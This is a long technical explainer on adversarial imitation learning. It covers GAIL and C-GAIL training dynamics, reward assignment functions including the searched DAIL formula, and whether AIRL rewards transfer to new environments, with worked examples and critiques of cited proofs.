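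Without the entropy bonus, the policy fails to converge however small the step size is. It always goes left when w is positive and always goes right when w is negative. Starting from w = η/4, the reward alternates between η/4 and −η/4, and the policy switches actions every round. The average policy correctly goes left half of the time, but each individual policy is as far from that as possible. A smaller η shrinks the swings in the reward but not those in the policy.

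Theorems about methods without the entropy bonus often allow for cycling. According to *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024), several earlier guarantees apply to a randomized policy built from all the iterates, which the learner could use only by storing the old policies and picking one at random. Renard and colleagues keep the bonus and make the reward step proportional to 1/√T over T rounds, so that the policy can keep up with changes in the reward.

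If the policy also moves in small steps, the rotation returns. Let z be the log-odds of going left, and suppose the policy takes natural-gradient steps, z ← z + η(w − τz), at the same time as the reward updates. The eigenvalues at the solution are then −τ/2 ± √(τ²/4 − ¼). The Dirac-GAN with a zero-centred penalty has the same eigenvalues, with the penalty's strength in place of τ, so the entropy bonus damps the policy just as the penalty damps the discriminator. For τ below 1, the step size η must stay under 4τ.

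### GAIL as a pair of differential equations

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, apply this kind of analysis to GAIL itself. They let the training steps become infinitely small and treat every value of D(s, a) and π(a|s) as a free number instead of the output of a network. Their text describes D as the probability that a pair came from the expert, but their formulas train it to be the probability that it came from the learner. With D as the expert's probability, the equations are

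dD(s, a)/dt = ρ_E(s, a)/D(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)/(1 − D(s, a))

dπ(a|s)/dt = ρ_π(s) · A(s, a)

Here t is training time, ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, and ρ_π(s) is the learner's total discounted visits to state s. A is the advantage, which is how much an action's return exceeds the policy's average return from that state. It is computed from the reward −log(1 − D) − λ log π, whose second term is the entropy bonus.

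Ideally, training ends with π equal to the expert's policy and D = ½ everywhere. The first equation is then zero, so the discriminator stops changing. Luo and colleagues prove that the second equation is generally nonzero at this point, so the ideal outcome is not an equilibrium, and the policy would drift away from it even if training started there. This happens because the discriminator gives every action the same reward, log 2, which leaves nothing to oppose the entropy bonus. With λ = 0, the ideal outcome is an equilibrium.

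The proof's formula for A includes the entropy of later states but omits the bonus for the policy's current action. In a problem with one state, that formula would give zero for every policy. With the missing term restored, the theorem still holds in general.

### A shifted resting point

Luo and colleagues introduce the theorem in a paper about oscillating training curves, but the theorem does not show that GAIL oscillates. In the two-action problem, where the expert goes left 80 percent of the time, the advantage at the ideal outcome is −0.28λ for left and +1.11λ for right, so the policy drifts towards fifty-fifty.

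The policy does not drift far, because as soon as it goes left less often than the expert, the discriminator starts to reward left, and the two effects balance. For λ = 0.1, they balance at 76 percent left, with D equal to 0.51 for left and 0.45 for right. If the two action probabilities always add up to one, all eigenvalues at this point have negative real parts, and the slowest pair is about −1.2 ± 1.2i, so the policy spirals into this point and stops. The theorem therefore establishes a bias towards uniform behaviour, but no cycle.

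The size of the bias depends on the expert. A fifty-fifty expert causes none, because the bonus already favours that policy. The commuter from the lorry example would cause very little, because the bonus alone almost reproduces the commuter's habits. The theorem does not cover most of the original GAIL experiments, which Ho and Ermon ran without the bonus.

This version of GAIL is much more stable than the Dirac-GAN because the expert and the learner both take both actions. The discriminator therefore gets examples from each of them for every action, and its own loss pulls D back to a definite value. In the steering example, the expert's and learner's actions don't overlap in this way.

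### The controller and its one-step proof

In control theory, a controller is a term that an engineer adds to a system's equations to steer it to a chosen state. Luo and colleagues add one to each equation. To make the proof tractable, they cut every trajectory to a single step, so that each state-action pair evolves on its own. Let c be the probability of the state and π_E the expert's probability of the action. In this reference's convention the controlled system is

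dD/dt = cπ_E/D − cπ/(1 − D) − k(D − ½)

dπ/dt = −c log(1 − D) − cλ log π − cλ + u

u = cλ log π_E + c log ½ + cλ + α(π/π_E − 1)

The term with k pulls the discriminator towards ½. The term u cancels everything else in the policy's equation at the ideal outcome, which makes that outcome an equilibrium. Part of this cancellation is necessary only because the one-step equations don't require action probabilities to add up to one. If they did, terms that are equal for all actions would cancel without u.

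Stability then follows from the Jacobian at D = ½ and π = π_E. Its rows are

(−8cπ_E − k, −2c)

(2c, (α − cλ)/π_E)

Both eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix have negative real parts when the sum of the diagonal entries is negative and the determinant is positive. Here the sum is −8cπ_E − k − (cλ − α)/π_E, and the determinant is (8cπ_E + k)(cλ − α)/π_E + 4c². Both conditions hold whenever k is positive and α is less than cλ. The ideal outcome is then asymptotically stable, meaning that a system that starts close enough converges to it. Luo and colleagues write the last term of the determinant as −4c², apparently a sign error, and therefore assume more than they need.

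The matrix passes the test even with k = 0, so the system is stable without the discriminator's controller, but the controller affects how large the steps can be. Without entropy and with c = 1, the eigenvalues for an action that the expert takes one percent of the time are about −0.04 ± 2i when k = 0. This is nearly pure rotation, and simultaneous steps converge only if they are smaller than 0.02. With k = 1, the real part becomes −0.54 and the limit rises to 0.27. Rare actions are thus a plausible source of oscillation that the continuous equations do not show, and the k term damps it.

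The policy's controller cannot run in practice because u contains the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find. The C-GAIL algorithm therefore uses only the discriminator's controller. It subtracts (k/2)(D − ½)² from the discriminator's objective on both the expert's and the learner's data, and leaves the policy's objective unchanged. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting.

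The penalty also does not remove the bias. In the two-action problem with λ = 0.1, the policy settles at 76 percent left without the penalty, 75 percent with k = 1 and 69 percent with k = 10. The percentage falls because a flatter discriminator gives the policy less reward to offset the entropy bonus. The practical method is best understood as damping the discriminator, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) groups it with other attempts to stabilize adversarial imitation through better discriminator training.

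### C-GAIL on simulated robots

The main experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator with standard robot control tasks. Adding the penalty to GAIL raised the average return on the ant from 2,087 to 2,411 (expert 2,408) and cut the standard deviation from 187 to 21. On the half-cheetah, the average rose from 3,293 to 3,435 (expert 3,465) and the standard deviation fell from 239 to 50. On the other three tasks, GAIL was already within 2 percent of the expert, so the main gain was again a lower standard deviation. Behavioural cloning, which has no adversarial training to stabilize, matched or exceeded the expert's average on every task except the ant.

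Luo and colleagues also added the penalty to GAIL-DAC, a stronger variant that reuses old data. They gave it four demonstrations per task and averaged over five runs. The last two columns show how many million updates each method needed to reach 95 percent of the maximum return:

| Task | Return, GAIL-DAC | Return, with penalty | Updates, GAIL-DAC | Updates, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
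| Hopper | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Reacher | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Walker | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The return curves also swung less, by a factor of more than three on the walker and about ten on the ant. By the end of training, the distance between the states visited by the learner and the expert was less than half as large on all five tasks. With plain GAIL, all three tested values of k (0.1, 1 and 10) generally brought the curves to the expert's level sooner and with less oscillation, so the method does not need careful tuning.

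Imitating the expert more closely can lower the score. When Luo and colleagues added the penalty to DiffAIL, a variant whose discriminator uses a diffusion model, the return on the ant task dropped from 5,143 to 4,207. The expert scored 4,228, so the penalized learner matched the expert better even though its return was lower. On five Atari games, the penalty raised the average score on four and lowered it slightly on Seaquest. In Pong, both versions stayed near zero, while the expert scored 21.

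These results are good evidence that restraining the discriminator steadies training, but weaker evidence that cycling was the original problem, because a noisy policy also makes the return curve jump. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) measures the jumps by smoothing each return curve and averaging the absolute difference between the raw and smoothed versions. GAIL's figure ranged from 6.4 on the hopper to 10.1 on the ant. RAIL, the method compared with it, had lower figures on three tasks but a higher figure of 14.8 on the ant. This measure also does not distinguish noise from cycling. Plotting the policy against the reward would, since in a rotation one lags the other by a quarter of a cycle, as y lags x in the bilinear game.

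## Reward signals that vanish or explode

The discriminator affects the policy only through the reward, so the formula for that reward matters too. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* divides adversarial imitation into two steps. In density-ratio estimation, the discriminator estimates how much more often the expert visits a state-action pair than the policy does. Reward assignment then converts this ratio into the reward the policy is trained to maximize. Training can fail if the reward is nearly the same everywhere, or if it is enormous at a few pairs.

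### Four reward assignment functions

Let ℓ be the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the policy's. It is positive at pairs the policy visits less often than the expert and negative at pairs it visits more often. For an ideal discriminator, ℓ = log D − log(1 − D). Two of the four common functions use softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), which is close to zero for very negative x and close to x for large x.

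| Method | Reward | D = 0.01 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | softplus(ℓ) = −log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| AIRL | ℓ | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |
| GAIL heuristic | −softplus(−ℓ) = log D | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ exp(ℓ) | 0.05 | 0 | −454.9 |

GAIL's reward function is almost flat at low D. When D rises from 0.001 to 0.01, GAIL's reward rises by only 0.009, while the AIRL and heuristic rewards rise by 2.3. An untrained policy, whose behaviour is easy to distinguish from the expert's, therefore gets little guidance from GAIL's reward. As D approaches 1, the GAIL and AIRL rewards grow without limit. The three rewards also differ in sign, which can bias a policy for or against ending an episode early.

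The last method comes from Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. They show that each method minimizes a different measure of the distance between the two occupancy measures. AIRL minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which mainly penalizes a policy for going where the expert does not. FAIRL targets the forward KL divergence, which mainly penalizes it for missing places where the expert goes. GAIL minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise. (They write GAIL's reward as log D, the version that the table lists as the heuristic.)

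FAIRL's reward peaks at 0.37 where the policy visits a pair about 2.7 times as often as the expert, and it falls steeply where the expert visits more often. The expected reward equals minus the forward KL divergence, up to a constant factor. But a policy update treats the reward as fixed, although ℓ, the log ratio of expert to policy visits, changes whenever the policy does. Suppose the expert goes left half the time and the learner 60 percent of the time. FAIRL's reward is then 0.15 for left and −0.28 for right, so the update makes the learner go left even more often. With exact ratios, a reward that always increases with ℓ pulls the policy towards the expert, but FAIRL's reward increases only while ℓ is below −1.

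### When the discriminator is always right

If the discriminator separates the two data sets perfectly, D is zero for everything the policy does, and every action earns the same reward c. The policy gradient in a given state is then

Σ π(a|s) · c · ∇log π(a|s) = c · ∇Σ π(a|s) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. The same holds for whole episodes of a fixed length. The policy has no reason to prefer one action to another, however bad its behaviour is.

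Perfect separation is easy to achieve in robotics. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier theorems about GANs, which show that if two sets of data do not overlap, or occupy only thin surfaces in a larger space, some discriminator classifies them with perfect accuracy and has zero slope on both. Unlike a GAN's generator, a policy is trained on reward values and not directly on this slope, but a zero slope still means that small changes in behaviour do not increase the reward.

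Diwan and colleagues tested this with adversarial motion priors (AMP), a method related to GAIL that teaches simulated humanoids from recorded motion. They trained a walking policy on 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, froze it, and retrained the discriminator. In every case, the discriminator's accuracy reached 100 percent within 75 iterations, and its output on the policy's motions fell to zero. The experiment shows that the discriminator can become perfect, but this may not usually happen in ordinary training, where the discriminator takes far fewer steps between policy updates.

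A reward that neither vanishes nor explodes can still be arbitrary. A discriminator learns only from the expert's data and the policy's recent data, so its output elsewhere depends on how the network extrapolates. A policy update can move behaviour into regions that neither set of data covers. When Diwan and colleagues froze a policy and kept training the discriminator, the rewards for that policy varied widely, although less so later in training.

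AMP still works despite both problems. Their alternative avoids them by learning a fixed reward before policy training starts, but AMP had a lower average pose error on four of six tasks and tied on a fifth. They say the reason is an open question and suggest that the constantly changing inputs may keep the discriminator from becoming perfect.

Restraining an overconfident discriminator does not always help either. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, trained a large robot policy with 7 billion parameters to imitate a stronger one at placing objects on a plate. The policy started at 26.2 percent success:

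| Discriminator | Policy learning rate | Discriminator accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 updates per round, sees states and actions | at most 0.00001 | 99.8% | 25.4% |
| 8 updates per round, smoothed labels | at most 0.00001 | 70–80% | about 26% |
| Sees joint positions only, weight decay, replay | 0.000002 | 78% | 26.2% |
| Same as the previous row | 0.00005 | not reported | 68.8% |

The first discriminator saturated within a few steps. The next two did not, but the policy improved only when its learning rate was raised. The runs differ in several settings, and Zhu and Wang did not try the saturated discriminator with the higher rate, so that combination might have failed too. When they used random noise as the reward, the success rate during training peaked at 42 percent. A brief peak in a training curve is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward works.

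A discriminator can also be too weak. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a game with a peg and a ball, froze GAIL's discriminator according to a rule based on its accuracy. Training was stable, but the resulting play was poor. The discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55 and 60 percent, and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 that a coin flip would give. It had still learned something useful, since its output fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, as it should for expert play. But the output varied over such a narrow range that the reward was weak, so in this case stable training was a sign of a weak discriminator.

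### Gradient penalties, smaller discriminators and replay

A gradient penalty damps oscillation and can also restore a reward gradient for the policy to follow. In the steering example, suppose the expert holds the wheel at 0 and the learner holds it at 0.5. An unrestricted discriminator can drop abruptly between the two, so that D is near zero for every angle around 0.5. If the slope of ℓ cannot be steeper than 1, the best discriminator falls in a straight line from ℓ = 0.25 at the expert to −0.25 at the learner. D is then 0.56 at the expert and 0.44 at the learner, and every small turn towards zero raises the reward.

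A function with such a limit L on its slope is called Lipschitz-continuous. The limit also matters for the critic, a network that many algorithms use to predict total future reward. If each time step can stretch the distance between two nearby states by a factor of C, then after t steps their rewards can differ by L · Cᵗ times the original distance. With a discount factor γ, the difference in total reward is at most L/(1 − γC) times that distance, provided γC is below 1. For γ = 0.99, this means C must be below about 1.01. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) calls the growth by Cᵗ "compounding variations" and shows that it can make the critic's slopes explode when the reward's slope has no limit.

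Blondé and colleagues used an off-policy form of GAIL, which trains the policy on stored data from earlier rounds. Discriminators without a slope constraint gave the worst results, and those trained with the slope penalty gave the best. They conclude that limiting the slope is necessary for the method to learn anything on the modest hardware they used. In a later large comparison, weight decay and dropout often did as well as the penalty. Blondé and colleagues explain this by noting that both limit slopes indirectly.

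The gradient penalty does not always help. When Zhu and Wang continued their successful run with it, the share of attempts that succeeded at some point barely changed, from 68.8 to 69.1 percent, and the share still successful at the end fell from 46.5 to 41.0 percent. Making four policy passes over each batch of data instead of one raised the two figures to 76.6 and 58.6 percent.

Label smoothing, another common remedy, trains the discriminator towards targets such as 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. Where only the policy's data occur, the best D is then 0.1, which stops ℓ from falling below −2.2. The reward there is still just as flat, so smoothing can make the discriminator look healthier without giving the policy a better signal.

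Engineers can also shrink the discriminator or its input, which makes the classes harder to separate, but the discriminator may then miss what matters. Zhu and Wang reduced the input from 64 numbers to eight joint positions, which contain no information about where the object is. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, found a similar trade-off in training humanoid robots to recover from pushes, using a discriminator whose input is a short window of motion. With windows of 1, 4, 8 and 16 steps, the robot stayed upright in 28, 49, 91 and 34 percent of trials. They attribute the drop at 16 steps to the larger input and to small timing differences between the reference data and real rollouts, which a long window exaggerates.

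Replay trains the discriminator on behaviour from several earlier rounds as well as the latest one. This covers more of the space and makes the reward change more slowly, but ℓ compares the expert with a mixture of old policies instead of the current one. If all of these policies are far from the expert, the discriminator can still separate the data perfectly.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial training to language models, combines replay with more discriminator steps per policy update. It takes the extra steps because a single one leaves the discriminator lagging behind the policy, which makes the reward noisy. Zhu and Wang cut the number of steps because their discriminator had become too accurate. The right number evidently depends on whether the discriminator is behind the policy or ahead of it.

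Lee and colleagues combine replay and a gradient penalty with a bounded reward. Their discriminator learns to give reference motion a score of 1 and the policy's motion a score of −1, and the reward is

max(0, 1 − ¼(score − 1)²)

This reward always lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot explode. But it can vanish, because a perfect discriminator scores all of the policy's motion −1, which makes the reward zero. The robot would then still receive the separate task reward that Lee and colleagues use.

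### Exploding gradients with deterministic policies

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite failure in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They tested five versions of GAIL. Three used deterministic policies, which always pick the same action in a given state, and two used stochastic policies, which sample actions from a distribution. They ran each version eleven times on each of three simulated robots (a hopper, a half-cheetah and a walker), changing only the random seed. All three deterministic versions failed in some runs, usually early and without recovering. Every stochastic run converged but needed roughly ten times as much data as a successful deterministic run.

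Their introduction gives an average failure rate of over 36 percent for the deterministic versions. The only count given for this figure is four failures in eleven runs (36.4 percent) of one algorithm, SD3, on one robot, the walker. A 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is 11 to 69 percent, so the experiment shows that such failures are common but does not measure the rate precisely.

To explain exploding gradients, Wang and colleagues model a nearly deterministic policy as a bell curve around a preferred action h, with standard deviation σ, and let σ shrink to zero. They prove that with an ideal discriminator, the gradient then grows without limit with at least the probability that the expert's action a differs from h. A corollary extends this to imperfect discriminators. The proof relies on the factor (a − h)/σ², the rate at which the log-probability of the expert's action changes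 as h moves. For a gap of 0.1, this factor is 10 when σ = 0.1 and 1,000 when σ = 0.01. For a stochastic policy, σ stays fixed and the gradient is bounded.

The proof does not account for another factor in the same formula, the policy's probability density at the expert's action. For a fixed gap, this density shrinks much faster than 1/σ² grows. In the example, the product of the two factors falls from 24 to less than 10⁻¹⁷, and the remaining logarithm is far too small to offset this drop. The gradient explodes only if the gap shrinks along with σ, so the theorem does not explain what happens when the policy is clearly wrong.

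The critic is a more plausible cause. Deterministic algorithms of this kind shift each action in the direction that raises the critic's prediction fastest, so a steep reward can produce a steep critic and a huge policy update. The recorded discriminator outputs fit this account. In several deterministic runs, D came very close to 1 on the policy's own behaviour, even though the policy's actual return was near zero. GAIL's reward has no upper limit as D approaches 1. An ideal discriminator would not rate bad behaviour so highly, but Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that a discriminator often does when it becomes overconfident early in training, and that this causes reward spikes.

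Wang and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is to switch to AIRL's reward, which they prove exceeds any given ceiling over a smaller range of D than GAIL's does. But the difference is tiny. With a ceiling of 5, GAIL's reward is too high when D is above 0.99326, and AIRL's when D is above 0.99331. If AIRL's reward is more stable in practice, there must be another reason, perhaps its behaviour at low D.

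The second remedy, CREDO, caps the reward at 5. Across the same three robots, it made the SD3 runs much more consistent and reduced failures, while still using about a tenth of the data that a stochastic version needed. The text describes a cap on the reward, but the pseudocode removes expert examples with rewards above 5 from the discriminator's training data. Removing them would also restrain an overconfident discriminator, because it would no longer train on examples it already recognizes with near certainty.

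### A reward function found by search

Most of these remedies change the discriminator or trim the reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* instead searches for a better reward assignment function. It starts with the four functions in the table and gives pairs of them, along with their scores, to a language model (GPT-4.1-mini), which writes a new function as computer code. Each candidate then goes through complete adversarial training on Space Invaders from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. Its score is the Wasserstein distance between the resulting behaviour and the expert's, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other. The ten best functions go on to the next generation. After 200 candidates and about three hours, the winner was

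r = ½ · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

where sigmoid(ℓ) equals D. The method that uses this function is called DAIL, for Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning. Its reward is about 0.000001 at D = 0.01, 0.25 at D = 0.5 and 0.99 at D = 0.99, so unlike all four functions in the table it is bounded on both sides.

On Space Invaders, DAIL cut the distance to the expert by 20 percent compared with GAIL, the best of the original four reward functions. It also stayed ahead of GAIL on that game when the policy was trained with a different algorithm. The main tests used two other MinAtar games and five robot tasks in Brax, a physics simulator, with 16 random seeds each. DAIL clearly beat all four functions on MinAtar. On Brax it had the best average score, but AIRL had a slightly better median. FAIRL did badly in both sets of tasks, which *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*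 attributes to its unbounded penalties. FAIRL's reward also changes in the wrong direction near the expert's behaviour, which may also have contributed.

DAIL still depends on how the discriminator is regularized. These are average scores on the three MinAtar games, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1:

| Discriminator regularization | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
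| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalization (limits how much each layer can stretch its input) | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The averages include Space Invaders, the game used for the search. Without it, DAIL's lead with weight decay shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.06.

The proposed explanation for DAIL's stability is that its reward is bounded, which is known to make reinforcement learning more stable, and that it stays close to zero for very poor behaviour. During training, most values of ℓ lay between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that came from nearly random actions. At ℓ = −2, DAIL's reward is 0.002, less than a hundredth of its value at ℓ = 0. GAIL's is 0.13, almost a fifth of its value at zero, so differences among bad actions add noise. DAIL's policies also became more decisive during training, much like a policy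 trained on the true reward. Using either factor of DAIL's reward formula alone worked worse than using their product. Both factors are bounded and S-shaped, but they fall off less sharply at low ℓ.

Boundedness alone does not explain DAIL's performance. Another reward function, exp(ℓ/2) − 1, which comes from the squared Hellinger distance, has no upper limit, yet it averaged 1.02 over the five Brax tasks, against 1.00 for DAIL. It scored about zero on the two MinAtar games outside the search. DAIL's main advantage is therefore that it works in both kinds of task. The MinAtar results may depend as much on the sign of the reward as on its range, because those episodes can end early.

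The search adds another level to the nesting because evaluating each formula takes a complete adversarial training run. It also doesn't require the reward to be derived from an f-divergence, a family that includes the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences. With rewards derived this way, the policy is guaranteed to converge to the expert's behaviour if the discriminator is ideal in every round. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* lists the lack of this guarantee as a limitation of DAIL.

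However, the function it found appears to qualify. An f-divergence averages f(u) over the expert's visits, where u is the policy's occupancy divided by the expert's and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The matching reward is −f′(u). DAIL's reward can be written as 1/((1 + u)(1 + u²)), which always falls as u rises, so the corresponding f is convex. FAIRL's reward does not always fall as u rises, so it does not qualify. But the guarantee would require an ideal discriminator in every round, and even an ideal discriminator does not help when the policy's behaviour and the expert's do not overlap.

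## Convergence to a reward that carries the wrong information

The main reason to learn a reward and not just a policy is to reuse the reward, for example on a different road or with a different robot. A learned reward can fail in a new setting even when training has converged and the policy behaves like the expert.

### Potential-based shaping

The zero reward, which makes every policy optimal, is the extreme case of ambiguity, but rewards that look informative are ambiguous too. Let Φ be a potential, meaning any function that gives each state a number. Shaping changes the reward r to

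r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step adds the discounted potential Φ of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it again. Over an infinite run, all the potential terms cancel except −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's total reward therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity when the environment is known and the expert follows the model with the entropy bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions, and add that the reward can also take any value at state-action pairs the expert never visits. In the lorry example, the reward has three numbers (for waiting, overtaking and driving on), but the commuter's behaviour gives only one constraint on them, the odds of waiting. This leaves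 two degrees of freedom, one for each state.

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in the original environment, but can lead to a worse one when the environment changes. Suppose a driver's true reward is −1 for overtaking and 0 for everything else, so the driver never overtakes. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a potential of 0 behind the lorry and 10 on the clear road, the shaped reward is 0 for waiting, +7 for overtaking and −2 for each later step on the clear road. Those later steps total −8 after discounting, so overtaking is worth 7 − 8 = −1 and waiting is still best. If oncoming traffic instead forces the car back behind the lorry after every attempt, a policy trained on the same shaped reward pulls out at every step. Its discounted total is 35 under the shaped reward but −5 under the true reward.

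The shaped reward fails here because it credits the action regardless of what happens next. If it still depended on the state the car reached, each failed attempt would correctly receive −1.

### What AIRL learns at equilibrium

GAIL ideally ends with the same reward for every action, which cannot train a new policy. AIRL keeps more information because its discriminator contains the policy's own probabilities. When the policy matches the expert, D = exp f / (exp f + π) equals one half only if exp f = π, so

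f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where π_E is the expert's policy and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over actions. The second equality holds because, with the entropy bonus, the best policy picks actions in proportion to exp Q. The difference Q − V is the advantage. Since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted V of the next state,

f(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

AIRL thus recovers the true reward, shaped with V as the potential. Fu and colleagues call this reward "heavily entangled" because it scores each action by how the expert would have acted in the training environment.

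For the commuter, f is −0.29 for waiting and −1.39 for overtaking. On the road where every attempt to overtake fails, both actions lead back to the same place, so a policy trained on f with the entropy bonus waits 75 percent of the time, as the commuter did on the open road. A policy trained on the commuter's actual reward (−0.01 for waiting and zero otherwise) would wait about half the time, because overtaking no longer reduces the choices available later.

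### Separating the reward from the environment

To remove the shaping, Fu and colleagues let g, the part of f that the user keeps, depend only on the state. In a deterministic environment whose true reward also depends only on the state, the equilibrium requires

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

for every possible move from s to s′. Rearranging gives

γ[h(s′) − V(s′)] = r(s) − g(s) + h(s) − V(s)

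The right-hand side does not depend on s′, so h − V must be the same at all states that s can reach in one step. Two states are linked if some state can reach both in one step. If chains of links connect all the states, then h − V is the same everywhere, and g equals the true reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues call this requirement on the environment the decomposability condition.

They also prove that a reward can work under all possible dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. Such a reward cannot express many plausible preferences, such as a dislike of the act of overtaking. The restriction can also make imitation worse. On the half-cheetah task, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward, less than half its score with an unrestricted one.

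In their transfer tests, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall had moved, and a four-legged ant had to run after losing the use of two shrunken front legs. These are average scores over five runs:

| What the user transfers | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.8 | 130 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41 |
| GAIL policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −59 |
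| True reward, for comparison | −8.5 | 316 |

In the maze, a policy trained on the state-only reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. A policy trained on the unrestricted reward moved the point along its old path, which the wall now blocked. On the ant, training on the state-only reward gave less than half the score of training on the true reward.

### Disputes over AIRL's conditions

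Later users often found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the problem to the algorithm that trains the policy. They compared soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from fresh data and had no entropy bonus in their setup. On four simulated robots, AIRL learned to imitate the expert faster with SAC than with PPO, and its performance with SAC came close to the expert's.

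The ranking reversed for transfer. Zhang and colleagues tested three maze changes and two changes to the ant's legs, with five random seeds each. Rewards learned with SAC gave poor results in the new environments. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best and nearly matched training on the true reward.

Their explanation is that SAC leaves an extra term in the learned reward,

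γα E[log π*(a′|s′)]

where α is the weight of SAC's entropy bonus, π* is the expert's policy and a′ is the next action. This term depends on the expert's behaviour in the training environment, so it does not belong in a reward meant for other environments. However, the proof assumes that the expert maximizes reward alone while the learner also maximizes entropy. The extra term comes from this mismatch, so the theorem does not show that every use of an entropy bonus spoils the reward. AIRL's usual training reward, f − log π, already includes one, to which SAC adds a second.

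Zhang and colleagues also propose replacing the decomposability condition. Let P be the matrix of the expert's transition probabilities between states, and I the identity matrix. They argue that, as the discount factor approaches 1, AIRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant if P − I has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Their counterexample to the older condition has three states. The middle one leads to all three with equal probability, and each of the other two leads only to itself. All the states are linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2.

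However, the rank condition is not sufficient. Suppose an environment alternates between two states whatever the agent does. P − I then has rank 1, as required, but the agent's preference between the states cannot be inferred from its behaviour. The decomposability condition correctly excludes this case, since no state leads to both. The rank condition fails to exclude it because P averages over the expert's actions, whereas behaviour reveals a preference only when different actions have different consequences. The three-state example is inconclusive for the same reason. If the expert's choice determines which state comes next, the derivation above still recovers the reward.

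Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments whose transition probabilities are drawn at random. They conclude that AIRL's design is sound and that poor transfer comes from the variance of policy training. They still recommend PPO followed by SAC, but now because learning from old data makes the recovered reward less accurate. In their main random model, almost any state can lead to any other, unlike in a road or a maze, and the gap in the rank condition also affects their argument. The experiments therefore support the recommendation better than either explanation does.

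### Demonstrations from several environments

Watching the same expert in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity without requiring the reward to depend only on the state. A potential that can account for the expert's behavior on one road in place of a preference usually can't do so on another. On the blocked road, for instance, a driver who dislikes overtaking would behave differently from one with the shaped reward.

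Earlier theorems guaranteed that a learned reward would transfer to new environments if the learner knew the expert's exact policy in two environments that satisfy a rank condition. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the rank condition is not enough when the learner has only recordings of the expert's behavior. The two environments must also be sufficiently different. With a single expert in one environment, the paper guarantees transfer only for small changes to that environment.

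Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration. The method first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then chooses the environments where demonstrations would reveal most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. They prove that, after this first phase, the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In environments outside the available set, some error can remain however much data is collected, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward.

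They tested this on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, from either a set of ten training environments or one member of it. The figures give the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the first column the training environments all differ from each other to a similar degree, and in the second some are much more alike than others:

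| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, learner chooses environments | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
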